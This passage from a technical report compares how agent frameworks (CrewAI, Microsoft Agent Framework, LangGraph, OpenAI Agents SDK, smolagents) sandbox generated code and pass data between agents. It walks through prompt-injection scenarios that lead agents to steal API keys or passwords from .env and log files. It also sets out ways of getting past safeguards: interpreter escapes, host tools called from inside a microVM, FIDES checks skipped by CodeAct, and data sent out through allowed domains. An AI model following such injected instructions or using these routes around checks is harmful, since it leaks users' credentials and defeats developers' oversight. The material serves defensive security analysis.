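The last two flaws in the table probably do not depend on the code interpreter, although SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* reported that all four do. The document search and the JSON loader are separate tools that work outside the interpreter's container, so even a working container would not have restricted them. CrewAI eventually fixed these flaws in the tools themselves. A crew that used the JSON loader but never ran generated code was probably exposed too.

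Neither CERT/CC nor SecurityWeek reports that anyone exploited the flaws. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting crewai-tools package* (2026) lists an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System of a 0.02% chance that attackers will exploit CVE-2026-2287 in the next 30 days, which is at the 7th percentile of known vulnerabilities. The score doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do, for example to a company whose agents read email from strangers on a server that stores many credentials.

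### From a documented fallback to removal

CrewAI first told CERT/CC that the fallback was a documented feature, that Docker was the primary environment, and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. The documentation did eventually describe the fallback. But in May 2025 CrewAI had told developers that Docker must be installed and running, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that the tool would stop without it.

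The company also pointed out that the tool checked for Docker before every execution. This is a weak defence, because the tool still ran the code when the check failed. If Docker crashed during a task, one piece of code would run in a container and the next in SandboxPython. CrewAI conceded that users might expect Docker isolation throughout and described the fallback as silent, although its documentation stated that the tool printed the chosen mode to the program's output. It planned to block ctypes and add clearer warnings, and was evaluating an option to fail closed, meaning the tool would refuse to run code without Docker. Unless CrewAI made this the default, it would have protected only the developers who turned it on.

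CrewAI removed CodeInterpreterTool in version 1.14.0, released on 7 April 2026. It also deprecated allow_code_execution, which no longer had a tool to add, and introduced checks on file paths and web addresses. A preview version on 15 March had already fixed an escape from the interpreter, but the changelog doesn't identify which one, and CERT/CC's note two weeks later still listed blocking ctypes as a plan. Removal is stricter than the option CrewAI had been considering, because it leaves no weaker interpreter to fall back to. Older versions still have the fallback, and CERT/CC advises developers who use them to remove or restrict the tool and monitor whether Docker is available.

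It is less clear whether CrewAI has fixed all four flaws. In its note, last revised on 20 May 2026, CERT/CC still says that the vendor has addressed some of the vulnerabilities but not all, and that no complete patch is available. The same note includes a statement from CrewAI, also dated 20 May, that current releases fix all the issues. CERT/CC most likely added the statement without rewriting its own text from March, but it has not confirmed the fixes.

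CrewAI's claim to have fixed the two interpreter flaws is easy to accept because the tool is gone. Consistent with this, Snyk lists only versions before 1.14.0a4, a preview of the April release, as affected by CVE-2026-2287. The other two fixes depend on how well the new checks work. More than 20 CrewAI tools use them to keep file access within permitted directories and to block requests to private networks and to the internal addresses where cloud servers keep their credentials.

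CrewAI has since had to strengthen the address checks. In June it fixed a flaw in its web-scraping tools that let requests bypass the checks when a site redirected them to a different address. In August it began checking every redirect and the address the program actually connects to. These later problems may not have affected the cases Porat reported, but they show that internal services could not yet be considered safe from CrewAI's tools when the statement was made in May. Developers can turn the new checks off with an environment variable.

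### What replaced it

CrewAI no longer includes a local sandbox for generated code. As of version 1.15.21, released on 9 September 2026, its replacement is a set of tools for two hosted services, E2B and Daytona, added in version 1.14.3 on 25 April. CrewAI's documentation also recommends a third service, Modal. Developers now need an account with a provider and must send it their code and data, which some organisations may not allow.

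With either E2B or Daytona, an agent can have separate tools for shell commands, Python and files. The generated code can't access the host's project directory, so it can use only the project files that someone copies into the sandbox. The strength of the isolation depends on the provider, since E2B uses microVMs and Daytona can use ordinary containers.

CrewAI's *E2B Sandbox Tools* describes three settings for how long a sandbox lasts. By default, the tool creates a new sandbox for every call and deletes it afterwards. With `persistent=True`, it creates one on the first call and reuses it until the program exits. A developer can also supply the ID of an existing sandbox, which the tool uses but never deletes.

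The default is the safest setting, but it is awkward for programming because an agent can't save a file in one call and run it in the next. E2B's *CrewAI*, a guide to using the two products together, therefore gives its data-analysis agent a persistent tool. E2B explains that the Python session then keeps its imports and variables, so the agent can fix an error and continue from where it was.

A persistent sandbox also keeps anything else that enters it. CrewAI warns that if a developer supplies an access token for the first call, every later call can read it, including one that follows instructions from a hostile web page. Agents can also add secrets themselves. The shell and Python tools accept environment variables with each call, so a model with a password in its context can send it to the sandbox. CrewAI lists no network setting for its E2B tools, so a developer who wants to block outgoing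 traffic has to do so through E2B.

CrewAI and E2B disagree about how the sandbox's default 300-second time limit works. CrewAI calls it a limit on idle time. According to E2B, CrewAI sets the limit when it creates or connects to a sandbox and doesn't renew it after each call. If E2B is right, an agent could lose its files after five minutes while it is still working.

### Whether two agents share a sandbox

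In CrewAI a persistent sandbox belongs to a tool object, not to an agent or a crew. CrewAI's *Daytona Sandbox Tools* explains that each persistent tool creates its own sandbox unless the developer passes it the ID of another tool's sandbox. E2B describes its persistent tools in similar terms. Sharing therefore depends on how the developer sets up the tools:

| Setup | What survives between calls | Do two agents share it? |
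|---|---|---|
| Default tools | Nothing inside the sandbox | No |
| A separate persistent tool for each agent | Files and installed packages, plus variables in E2B's Python tool | No |
| The same persistent tool object for both agents | The same | Yes, because the object has one sandbox |
| Separate tools with the same sandbox ID | The same, until someone deletes the sandbox or it times out | Yes |

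Developers can easily put tools in separate sandboxes when they need to share one, or let agents share a sandbox when they shouldn't. CrewAI's example of a persistent E2B session creates a shell tool and a file tool without giving them a common ID. If these work like the Daytona tools, a file that the agent saves with one won't be available to the other, even though CrewAI recommends persistent mode for this kind of work. Conversely, a developer who creates one persistent tool and adds it to every agent's list puts all the agents in the same sandbox. A programmer and a tester may well need that, but if one of them followed instructions on a hostile web page and saved a file, the other could then run it.

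Agents with separate sandboxes can still receive each other's tool output. Each tool returns its output to the CrewAI program, and from there it can enter a task result, the crew's memory and another agent's prompt. CrewAI and E2B both advise developers to treat this output as untrusted.

CrewAI has no interpreter of its own to fall back on if a hosted service is unavailable. Before version 1.15.9, released on 29 July 2026, it could report a failed tool call as a success, so a task might have appeared to finish normally when its code had never run.

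## Microsoft Agent Framework: a small virtual machine for each block of code

Microsoft Agent Framework is the successor to AutoGen and to Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's earlier toolkit for adding language models to applications. According to Microsoft (2026), version 1.0 came out on 2 April 2026 for Python and .NET, the company's programming platform. An optional package runs agents' code in a microVM on the developer's machine, whereas AutoGen used a Docker container. But any tools the code calls still run on the host, outside the microVM.

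### What the agents in a workflow share

In the framework's handoff pattern, one agent passes control of a conversation to another. The developer lists the permitted handoffs. In an example from Microsoft, a triage agent can pass a customer to a billing agent or a technical agent. The framework gives the triage agent a tool for each handoff, and the agent's model chooses when to call each one. The billing agent has no tool for reaching the technical agent, so no message can make it transfer a customer there.

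The list of handoffs controls which agent acts next, but not what that agent reads. If a customer has given the triage agent a card number, a developer can't rely on the list to keep the number from the technical agent.

Agents can also share files. For long tasks, the framework offers a set of standard components called a harness. One component saves an agent's notes in a separate directory for each session. Another gives the agent general read and write access to files. If two agents use this second component with the same storage, they can read and overwrite each other's work. An agent can also start child agents that work on subtasks in parallel, which makes such collisions more likely.

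### How a block of code runs

An agent normally requests one tool call, waits for the result and then requests the next. With CodeAct, the model instead writes a short program that calls several tools. Microsoft's package for this is called agent-framework-hyperlight, after Hyperlight, the software that creates its microVMs. Microsoft's *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026) uses the example of an agent comparing the weather in Seattle and Amsterdam:

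1. The developer registers a function called get_weather with the package, which hides it from the model as an ordinary tool.
2. When the agent starts work, the package gives it a single tool, execute_code, and adds instructions that describe the sandbox and the functions available there.
3. The model writes a Python program that uses call_tool to request get_weather for each city, then compares the results.
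4. Hyperlight runs this program in a microVM.
5. Each time the program uses call_tool, Hyperlight passes the function's name and arguments to the host. The framework runs get_weather there and returns the result to the program.
6. The program prints its comparison, and the framework adds the printed text to the agent's context.

Only the program's output enters the model's context, so a program could fetch a hundred customer records and print just the total without the model receiving the records. This is a useful side effect, but it doesn't reliably isolate the context, because the model writes the program and can write one that prints everything.

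In April 2026, Microsoft described the microVM as freshly created for every call. According to the current documentation, Microsoft's *agent-framework-hyperlight* (2026), the package can reuse a microVM, but first restores a snapshot, a saved copy of its initial state. In both cases, Python variables don't survive from one block to the next, so a developer who wants to keep data between blocks has to save it in files.

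The package stops a program after 30 seconds unless the developer sets another limit. It can't interrupt a function running on the host, so a slow get_weather call could keep the agent waiting past that limit.

### What the program can access

By default, the program can't read the host's files or connect to the network. Microsoft's *Hyperlight CodeAct* describes three settings that relax this:

| Setting | What the program gains |
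|---|---|
| `workspace_root` | A directory from the host, which it can read at /input |
| `file_mounts` | Other host directories, at paths the developer chooses |
| `allowed_domains` | Web requests to the listed domains, if necessary only with certain methods |

With file access enabled, the program can also write files to /output. The package attaches them to the tool's result, up to 20 files and 20 MiB in total.

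These defaults are much stricter than those of AutoGen's Docker executor, which leaves the network open. But a program could still send data out through any domain the developer allows. Even if the developer permits only GET requests, which normally fetch a page, the program can put a stolen password in the address it requests, and the domain's owner would then receive the password.

When a tool fails, the host sends the program only a generic error by default, because the original message might contain a password or other sensitive data. Developers can turn on detailed errors, which make faults easier to fix.

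The strict setup limits what coding agents can do. Installing a Python library on the host doesn't make it available in the microVM, and the package offers no way to install one there. An agent could use this sandbox to filter records or add up orders, but it would struggle to run the tests of an ordinary software project, which usually depend on several libraries. AutoGen's container is better suited to running those tests.

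### Release status and supported machines

The Hyperlight package began as an alpha release in April 2026. The newest version Microsoft lists, 1.0.0b261112, is a beta dated 12 November 2026. It supports Python 3.11 to 3.15 on Linux and Windows machines with 64-bit Intel or AMD processors. macOS support was "on the way" in April but is still not listed.

The machine must also have hardware virtualization available, through KVM on Linux or the Windows Hypervisor Platform on Windows. Rented servers may not offer it, because they are often virtual machines themselves. The .NET version is in preview, and Microsoft warns that projects using it can't be built until the company publishes a component that this version depends on.

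If the microVM is unavailable, the package fails closed. The execute_code tool returns an error when it tries to create the sandbox.

Mac users can choose a related beta package that runs code in Monty, a Python interpreter written in Rust. Monty runs without a virtual machine, so isolation depends on the interpreter's own checks. This makes it closer to CrewAI's withdrawn SandboxPython than to Hyperlight. But Monty supports only a subset of Python and can't import libraries from the host, which should prevent the kind of escape that ctypes allowed in CrewAI.

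Monty also denies access to files and the network by default. But according to Microsoft's *agent-framework-monty* (2026), Monty's `workspace_root` setting lets code write to the host directory as well as read it. A developer who moves a program from Hyperlight to Monty could unintentionally give generated code write access to the project.

### A confined program with an unconfined tool

Suppose a developer registers a function, read_file, so that an agent can answer questions about a project. The function opens any path it receives. The agent then reads a web page containing a prompt injection, and its model writes a program to steal the API key in the project's .env file.

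The program first tries to open .env directly. This fails because the developer hasn't mounted the project directory, so the file doesn't exist inside the microVM. The program then uses call_tool to run read_file on the same path. Hyperlight is working as designed, but read_file runs in the framework's own process, with the permissions of the user who started it, and returns the key.

Because the network is off, the program can't send the key anywhere itself. But it can pass the key to another function on the host, such as one that posts comments to a website, and the `allowed_domains` setting doesn't apply to that function. The program could also print the key, which would put it in the agent's context, where any of the agent's other tools might leak it.

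Microsoft presents this split as the purpose of the design. The functions on the host need access to files and passwords, but the developer has reviewed them, while nobody has reviewed the program the model has just written. The split is sensible if the functions are narrow. The attack above would fail if read_file could open only the project's documentation. Microsoft recommends writing such narrow functions rather than loosening the sandbox's isolation from the host.

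A function that is safe when used as its developer intended can be dangerous when a hostile program chooses the arguments. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that flaws in Semantic Kernel, since fixed, could have let attackers use prompt injection to run code on the host. It advised developers to treat every tool argument a model can influence as attacker-controlled.

Running the whole agent program in a virtual machine would isolate the functions too. Microsoft sells this as a cloud service called Foundry Hosted Agents, which gives each session its own isolated virtual machine. This setup would protect the developer's computer from a carelessly written read_file function, but the function could still read any passwords stored in that virtual machine.

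### One approval for the whole block

Developers can require a person's approval before a tool runs. With an ordinary tool, the framework shows each call to the user, who can reject it. With CodeAct, the model makes only one call, to execute_code, and the program calls other functions as it runs. The user therefore approves or rejects the program once, before it starts.

Suppose the program fetches a list of customers and uses a send_email function to write to each of them. A user asked to approve the code can see the loop, but not the addresses or whether it will send three emails or three thousand, because the program fetches the list only when it runs.

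The rule can also lead to unnecessary requests. If any registered function needs approval, the framework requests it before every block of code, even one that never calls that function. Adding send_email would therefore trigger a request even when the code only compares the weather. Users who see many such requests may start approving them without reading the code.

Microsoft recommends keeping functions such as send_email as ordinary tools, which the model has to call one at a time. Lightweight, read-only functions can go in the sandboxed program. In its announcement, Microsoft acknowledges that approval is deliberately simple for now and asks developers whether they would prefer a prompt for each call inside the program, an audit afterwards or automatic rules.

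### Microsoft's benchmark

Microsoft argues for CodeAct mainly on speed and cost. In its benchmark, an agent calculates the total value of each user's orders. There are eight users with a handful of orders each, and the agent has five functions for finding users, orders, discounts and tax rates and for calculating the cost of each order line. The task takes dozens of function calls.

Microsoft ran the task once with ordinary tool calls and once with CodeAct, using the same model, functions, prompt and output format:

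| Method | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls | 27.81 seconds | 6,890 |
| CodeAct with Hyperlight | 13.23 seconds | 2,489 |
| Reduction | 52.4% | 63.9% |

The saving is plausible, because the agent no longer has to send a growing context back to the model after each round of calls. But the figures come from one run of a task that suits CodeAct very well. Microsoft doesn't report how much the results vary between runs or whether both agents calculated the right totals. It calls the benchmark "one data point" and expects little benefit for agents that make only one or two calls.

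The benchmark shows that an agent can use a microVM and still finish sooner than one making ordinary tool calls, which removes a common reason for going without a sandbox. It doesn't measure the microVM's overhead, which would require running the same generated program with and without one. It also isn't evidence about security, because it contains no hostile text and no attempt to escape the sandbox.

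### FIDES: following data through a run

The framework can also restrict tools according to what the agent has read, using FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is public, private or, for the most sensitive personal data, user_identity.

When an agent's context contains several pieces of data, FIDES gives the whole context the most restrictive label of each kind. An untrusted public web page and a trusted private file together make the context untrusted and private. Before a tool runs, ordinary program code compares these labels with the tool's rules. This check doesn't use the model, so a prompt injection can't bypass it by manipulating the model.

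Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker submits a report with hidden instructions to read .env and publish its contents in a comment. The developer has labelled the agent's data sources and set two rules: the post_comment tool can't run when the context is private, and write_file can't run when it is untrusted. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, the labels change as follows:

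| Action | Context afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Read .env | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Post the contents as a comment | Untrusted, private | Blocked because the context is private |
| Change a project file instead | Untrusted, private | Blocked because the context is untrusted |

Developers can set FIDES to prompt the user for approval instead of blocking a call. The decision then depends on whether the user spots the attack.

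By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the agent's main model, replacing it with a reference. If the agent needs a summary, FIDES sends the text to a second model that has no tools. This second model might follow instructions hidden in the text, but it can only produce more text, which FIDES also labels untrusted. The extra model call costs money, and the agent has to work from a summary that may leave out something important.

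The checks can also block legitimate work. Once the agent has read an untrusted bug report, its context stays untrusted for the rest of the run unless the developer removes the report. The agent in the example would therefore need someone's approval to correct a typo that an honest user had reported.

FIDES also depends on the developer labelling data correctly. Microsoft's May 2026 announcement says the framework treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Its later documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, but that is true only for integrity. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, FIDES treats their contents as public, and the rule on post_comment won't stop the agent from publishing them.

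FIDES is experimental and available only in Python. It has been part of the framework's core package since version 1.3.0, but developers have to turn it on.

### Why FIDES misses calls inside the program

Microsoft warns that it doesn't support using FIDES with the Hyperlight sandbox. FIDES runs as middleware, code the framework runs before and after each tool call an agent makes. When a sandboxed program uses call_tool, Hyperlight passes the request to the host function, bypassing that middleware. FIDES can therefore check the call to execute_code, but not the tool calls the program makes.

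In the GitHub example, the model could write one program that reads .env and posts the contents as a comment. When the program starts, the agent hasn't read anything private, so the rule on post_comment has nothing to block. The program then gets the key in .env from one host function and passes it to the other. FIDES labels neither the key nor the comment, and the microVM offers no protection because both functions run outside it.

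The package logs a warning if a developer registers a function that has FIDES settings, but it still runs the code. The warning is easy to miss, like AutoGen's warning about local execution. A setup can also be unsafe without triggering a warning, because FIDES applies default rules to functions without settings.

Microsoft advises developers to keep any tool that needs FIDES out of the sandboxed program and to put checks on permissions and destinations inside the host functions. In the GitHub example, keeping only post_comment and write_file out of the program wouldn't be enough. If read_file stayed in, the program could print the contents of .env, which would probably enter the agent's context with the default public label. The agent could then publish them with an ordinary call to post_comment, and FIDES would allow it.

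## LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK: what the next agent is allowed to see

LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK both let developers control in code what one agent passes to the next. LangGraph, from the company LangChain, represents an application as a graph of steps. The OpenAI Agents SDK lets one agent transfer a conversation to another agent or call it as a tool. In both libraries, the simplest setup passes nearly everything to the next agent.

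Suppose an online shop uses two agents to answer complaints. A diagnosis agent works out why a payment failed, and a writing agent drafts the reply to the customer. The diagnosis agent calls a tool that reads payments.log, a file that contains a database password. The writing agent doesn't need the password but may still receive it, depending on how the developer connects the two agents.

### Shared state in LangGraph

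A LangGraph program keeps its data in a state, which is a set of named fields such as `messages` and `customer_id`. Each step in the graph, called a node, is usually a Python function that reads the state and returns changes to it. For most fields, a new value replaces the old one, but developers normally set up `messages` so that LangGraph adds new messages to the end of the list.

If both agents are nodes that use the same `messages` field, the diagnosis agent adds its tool call, the text of the log and its conclusion to the list. The writing agent's node then sends the list, including the password, to its model.

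The developer can avoid this by having the second node send its model only the conclusion, although the node's code can still read the log.

A subgraph, which is a whole graph used as a step in a larger one, can have a state of its own. LangGraph offers two ways to connect it:

- If the two graphs have fields in common, the developer can add the subgraph directly as a node. LangGraph then passes the common fields in and out automatically.
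- If they have no fields in common, the developer writes a function that turns the larger graph's state into input for the subgraph, then turns the result back.

Only the second way reliably keeps the log from the writing agent. Its subgraph might have just two fields, `cause` and `draft`, and the developer's function would fill in `cause`. The password could then reach the writing agent only if the diagnosis agent's model had copied it into the cause. A subgraph that has private fields but also shares `messages` still receives the log.

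### What a thread keeps

LangGraph can save the state after each step using a component called a checkpointer. It stores these checkpoints under a thread ID that the program supplies. A later run with the same ID continues from the saved state, so a writing agent that joins the thread the next day and reads `messages` gets the previous day's log. A run with a new ID starts without those messages.

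Like AutoGen's team IDs, thread IDs don't control access. A web application that accepts a thread ID from the user's browser has to check that the thread belongs to that user. Deleting the password from the current list of messages still leaves it in the earlier checkpoints.

### Deep Agents: a fresh context and shared files

Deep Agents is LangChain's ready-made agent for long tasks, built on LangGraph. It can plan, work with files and delegate jobs to subagents. In releases up to early 2026, the main agent delegates by calling a tool named `task` with a description of the job. The subagent starts with its own instructions and that description, without the main agent's messages. It may make dozens of tool calls, but only its final message returns to the main agent.

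If the main agent does the diagnosis and a subagent writes the reply, the subagent's context contains the password only if the main agent's model put it in the description. It is safer to have a subagent diagnose the problem from the log and return one sentence about the cause, so that neither the main agent nor any later subagent needs to see the log.

Subagents can, however, share files. By default, Deep Agents keeps its files in a field of the LangGraph state instead of on disk. The program gives each subagent this field along with the job description, and merges any changes back afterwards. If the diagnosis agent has saved the log as a file, the writing subagent can open it with its ordinary file tools.

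The default storage can't run commands, so an agent that uses it has no working shell. A developer who wants a shell has to choose a back end that supports commands, either on the host or in a hosted sandbox from a company such as Modal or Daytona. The main agent and its standard subagents use the same back end, so they share any sandbox. With a hosted sandbox, the program that calls the model and the key for the model both stay outside, unless the developer copies the key in.

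### Handing over the conversation

Handoffs in the OpenAI Agents SDK work much like those in Microsoft Agent Framework. The model makes another agent active by calling a tool with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends handoffs when a specialist should be responsible for the next reply to the user.

By default, the new agent receives the whole conversation. The source code in OpenAI's *Handoffs* divides this into three parts:

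- `input_history` contains whatever the program passed in when the run began.
- `pre_handoff_items` contains everything the run produced before the current turn.
- `new_items` contains what the current turn produced, including the request for the handoff.

The log would normally be in the second part, because the diagnosis agent reads it on one turn and hands over on a later turn. So the writing agent receives the password even though nobody decided to send it.

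According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, version 0.6.0 began packing the earlier conversation into a single message for the next agent by default, and version 0.7.0 made this optional again. The packed message is labelled a summary in the code, but it is built from a transcript that includes tool results, so developers can't rely on the option to remove a password.

### What an input filter can remove

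An input filter is a function that the developer attaches to a handoff. The SDK gives the function all three parts of the history and sends the next agent whatever the function returns.

OpenAI's guide, also called *Handoffs*, describes a ready-made filter, `remove_all_tools`, that deletes tool calls and their results from the history. In the example, this removes the log. But if the diagnosis agent had written "the login with password hunter2 failed" in an ordinary message, the filter would leave it in place.

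The ready-made filter also had a bug until version 0.13.0: it sometimes failed to remove items from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A developer who used the filter to hide an MCP tool's result may therefore have passed it to the next agent.

A stricter filter would discard the history and build a new one from the customer's complaint and an error code. It would leave out anything the developer didn't think of, like the list of permitted imports in a Python interpreter. The writing agent would have less information about the case, so its replies might be worse.

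Even a good filter controls only what the next agent's model receives. OpenAI lets a filter hide items from the model while keeping them in the session history, which a later run may load. If the program streams its output to a screen, the filter can't remove what the program has already sent. Filters also don't work with conversations whose history OpenAI's servers manage.

### Calling the second agent as a tool

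Alternatively, the diagnosis agent can call the writing agent as a tool, which AutoGen also supports. OpenAI's *Agents* explains that the called agent then receives input written by the caller's model instead of the conversation history.

The password now reaches the writing agent only if the diagnosis agent's model includes it in the input. But that input is normally a single piece of free text, and the model might paste in half the log as context. According to OpenAI's *Tools*, developers can require structured input instead. If the only fields are an order number and an error code from a fixed list, and the program checks both, neither field can hold a password.

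A developer can also undo the separation by accident. The SDK lets the called agent use a stored session or conversation, and if it uses the diagnosis agent's, it can see the old messages. The two agents also share a Python object, which the SDK calls the context, that the program passes to tools. The SDK doesn't send this object to the model automatically, but if one of the diagnosis agent's tools stores the password there, one of the writing agent's tools can read it and return it to the model.

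The table shows where the password goes in each arrangement if the diagnosis agent has read the log and the writing agent has no file tools.

| Arrangement | What the writing agent's model receives | Does it get the password? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, shared `messages` | All messages and tool results | Yes |
| LangGraph, subgraph with no common fields | The fields the developer's function fills in | Only if one of them contains it |
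| Deep Agents, writing subagent | A description of the job | Only if the main agent's model includes it |
| Agents SDK, default handoff | The whole conversation | Yes |
| Agents SDK, handoff with `remove_all_tools` | The conversation without tool calls and results | Only if an ordinary message repeats it |
| Agents SDK, agent as a tool | Input written by the diagnosis agent's model | Only if the model includes it |

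### When both agents can read the file

Suppose the developer chooses one of the safer arrangements but gives both agents a tool for reading files in the same workspace. A customer ends their complaint with a request to quote the last twenty lines of payments.log in the reply. The writing agent's context doesn't contain the password yet, but its model follows the request, opens the file and includes the password from it in the draft reply.

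None of the arrangements in the table prevents this, because they control only messages. The developer also has to control access to the file, by removing the writing agent's file tool, moving the log or giving the agent its own workspace. OpenAI recommends separate workspaces for reviewers and coding subagents.

### Where the Agents SDK runs code

OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* announced SandboxAgent, an agent type added in version 0.14.0 that works in a sandbox with files and a shell. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* described the feature as beta in June 2026, but the October edition no longer does.

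OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* separates the harness from the compute. The harness is the program that calls the model, routes tool calls, handles approvals and keeps records. The compute is the sandbox, where commands run and files change. OpenAI prefers to keep the harness outside the sandbox, but accepts that keeping them together can be convenient for a prototype.

The SDK now has several places to run an agent's actions:

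| Option | Where the action runs |
|---|---|
| An ordinary Python function used as a tool | In the developer's own program |
| Shell tool with a local executor | Wherever the developer's function runs it |
| Hosted shell tool | In a container that OpenAI manages |
| SandboxAgent with Unix-local | In a workspace on the developer's Mac or Linux machine |
| SandboxAgent with Docker | In a local container |
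| SandboxAgent with a hosted provider | With one of seven companies, including E2B, Daytona and Modal |

OpenAI suggests starting with Unix-local, which needs no extra installation and can create a temporary workspace and clean it up after the run. OpenAI's *Sandbox clients* advises moving to Docker or a hosted provider for stronger isolation. The name "sandbox agent" is therefore a little misleading, because a developer who follows the first example doesn't get the container that many people would expect. That developer shouldn't assume that the agent can't reach the rest of the disk.

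The developer names the back end in the settings for each run. This makes the choice more visible than in AutoGen's helper function, which picks a back end automatically. OpenAI documents no automatic switch from Docker to Unix-local.

By default, a SandboxAgent can run shell commands and edit files. A writing agent with these defaults could open payments.log even if no one gave it a file-reading tool.

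### Which sandbox an agent gets

A SandboxAgent carries default settings, but the sandbox itself belongs to a session. At the start of a run, the SDK looks for a session in this order:

1. If the developer passes in a live session, the SDK uses it.
2. If the run is resuming from a saved run, the SDK resumes the sandbox session stored with it.
3. If the developer supplies a saved sandbox session separately, the SDK resumes that.
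4. Otherwise, the SDK creates a new sandbox.

One sandbox can therefore serve several runs, and two agents can share it. Separate sandboxes are easiest to arrange when one agent calls the others as tools, because each called agent can have its own run settings, back end and starting files. The developer should set these explicitly, because in source code from February 2026, before sandbox agents existed, a called agent without its own settings inherited the caller's. If that still holds, it may also inherit the caller's choice of sandbox.

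The developer lists a new sandbox's starting files, folders and accounts in a manifest. Paths in the manifest can't point outside the workspace. On back ends that support it, the manifest can create separate user accounts and groups, which would let the operating system stop one account from accessing another's files.

A new manifest can't add restrictions to a sandbox that is already running. It can add some files, but it can't remove existing ones or change the users, environment variables or mounted storage. If the diagnosis agent leaves the log in a live session, the developer can't hide it from the writing agent just by omitting it from that agent's manifest.

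Saved work has the same problem, because a snapshot copies the workspace into a later sandbox and the log would go with it. The SDK doesn't copy mounted remote storage into snapshots, but an agent can read that storage if the developer remounts it.

An optional memory feature gives information another route between agents. During a session, the SDK adds records of each run to a `sessions` folder in the workspace. When the session closes, it extracts lessons from those records into files, and a later run starts with a short summary of the lessons in its context. If the records include the log, an agent with a shell could find the password there, even if an input filter had kept it out of the handoff. Developers can give agents separate memory folders in one workspace, but this alone wouldn't stop an agent from opening another's folder with a shell command.

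### Who holds the credentials

When the harness runs outside the sandbox, the application can keep its own login details, billing and audit logs where generated code can't read them. The sandbox may still need some keys, for instance to download packages or open cloud storage. OpenAI tells developers to keep these keys out of prompts and task files, and to limit each storage key to the storage it is meant to open.

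A manifest can also pass keys to the sandbox as environment variables, which an agent with a shell can normally read. Marking a variable as ephemeral stops the SDK from saving it with the session but doesn't hide it while the sandbox is running.

OpenAI's hosted shell tool has a narrower option. Developers can disable the container's network or allow only listed domains. If they list domains, they can attach a secret to a particular one by name. An agent could then use a key for the shop's payment service without that key being available for every domain on the list.

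### Whether the model can police itself

LangChain's README for Deep Agents describes the project's approach as trusting the language model, so an agent can do anything its tools allow. Developers should therefore set limits in the tools and the sandbox rather than rely on the model to restrict its own actions.

OpenAI also gives developers controls outside the agent's instructions. Its *Guardrails and human review* describes automatic checks, called guardrails, and approvals that pause a run until a person or a policy decides. A guardrail can check a user's request, a tool call or the final answer.

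Some of these checks don't run after a handoff. According to OpenAI, an agent's input guardrails run only if that agent is the first in the chain. If the writing agent has an input guardrail that searches for passwords, it won't run when the diagnosis agent hands off to the writing agent. An output guardrail on the writing agent could catch a password in the final reply, but not one the agent had already sent out through a tool, so that tool needs its own check.

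## smolagents and OpenHands: sandboxing the code or the whole agent

OpenAI prefers to keep the program that calls the model outside the sandbox, so that only commands and file changes go in. Other developers put the whole agent system inside, including that program, the message history and any other agents. smolagents, Hugging Face's Python library for building agents, supports both arrangements. OpenHands, an open platform for software development agents, began by sandboxing only the agent's actions. Its current version can run the whole agent in a container but no longer requires one.

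Whether the agent's loop runs on the host or in the sandbox matters most for the API key that the agent normally needs to call its model. The key can stay on the host if the loop does. Otherwise it usually has to go into the sandbox, where the code that the agent writes may be able to read it.

### Agents that act by writing Python

A smolagents CodeAgent writes each action as a short Python program that calls its tools as functions, much like CodeAct in Microsoft Agent Framework. Roucher (2026) gives an example in *smolagents 1.25.0* of an agent that runs three web searches in one loop. He claims that agents need 30% fewer steps when they write code than when they output a list of tool calls.

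A CodeAgent therefore runs model-written code at every step, even to search the web. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, this code runs on the developer's own machine by default. It doesn't run in standard Python, though. smolagents has an in-process interpreter called LocalPythonExecutor, which handles a program as follows:

1. It parses the program into a syntax tree, which represents each operation separately. Text that isn't valid Python, such as a shell command, fails at this point.
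2. It works through the tree one operation at a time, using its own implementation of each. Any operation that the interpreter doesn't define causes an error.
3. When the program imports a module, the interpreter checks a list of permitted imports. The default list has 11 modules, such as `math` and `datetime`. Developers can add others, but have to permit submodules separately.
4. It blocks dangerous modules that a program tries to reach through permitted ones. For example, `random` contains a reference to `os`, which can run system commands, so a program might otherwise import `random` and call `random._os.system`.
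5. It counts operations and stops a program that exceeds the limit. A `while` loop can repeat at most one million times. The notes in *python executor*, a program built on the interpreter, put the overall limit at 10 million operations.

Hugging Face has added more checks over time. The interpreter now inspects every value an operation returns and blocks dangerous functions and modules. Since version 1.21.0, it has also blocked calls to "dunder" methods, whose names begin and end with two underscores. Code can use these methods to get from a harmless object to Python's internals. Recent versions also limit how long code can run.

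### Why the interpreter is not a sandbox

The interpreter checks the code the model writes, but functions inside a permitted module run as ordinary Python. Suppose a developer permits Pillow, an image library, so an agent can resize photos. An older edition of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* warns that a program could then fill the disk by saving thousands of images. The example program makes only permitted calls and loops 10,000 times, far below the limit.

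According to GitLab, attackers could also escape by using approved modules and functions to run anything on the host. Hugging Face fixed this flaw in version 1.17.0. In 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database listed another flaw, which came from an incomplete fix to an earlier one and has a public exploit (*CVE-2026-4963 Detail*). As with CrewAI's withdrawn interpreter, code that escapes runs in the process that holds the agent's keys.

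Hugging Face's warnings have become firmer. In August 2025 its tutorial called the local interpreter a first layer of security but noted that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. By May 2026, Roucher was describing the interpreter's protections as "best-effort mitigations only" and telling developers not to run untrusted code in it. Yet the first example in the same document creates a CodeAgent with a web-search tool without choosing a sandbox. Unless the default has changed, a developer who copies that example will run code in the local interpreter after the model has read web pages written by strangers.

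### Sending only the code to a sandbox

Developers can send the code elsewhere with a single setting, such as `executor_type="e2b"`. Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the reference for version 1.26.0, lists four remote executors:

| Executor | Where the code runs |
|---|---|
| Docker | A container, by default on the developer's machine |
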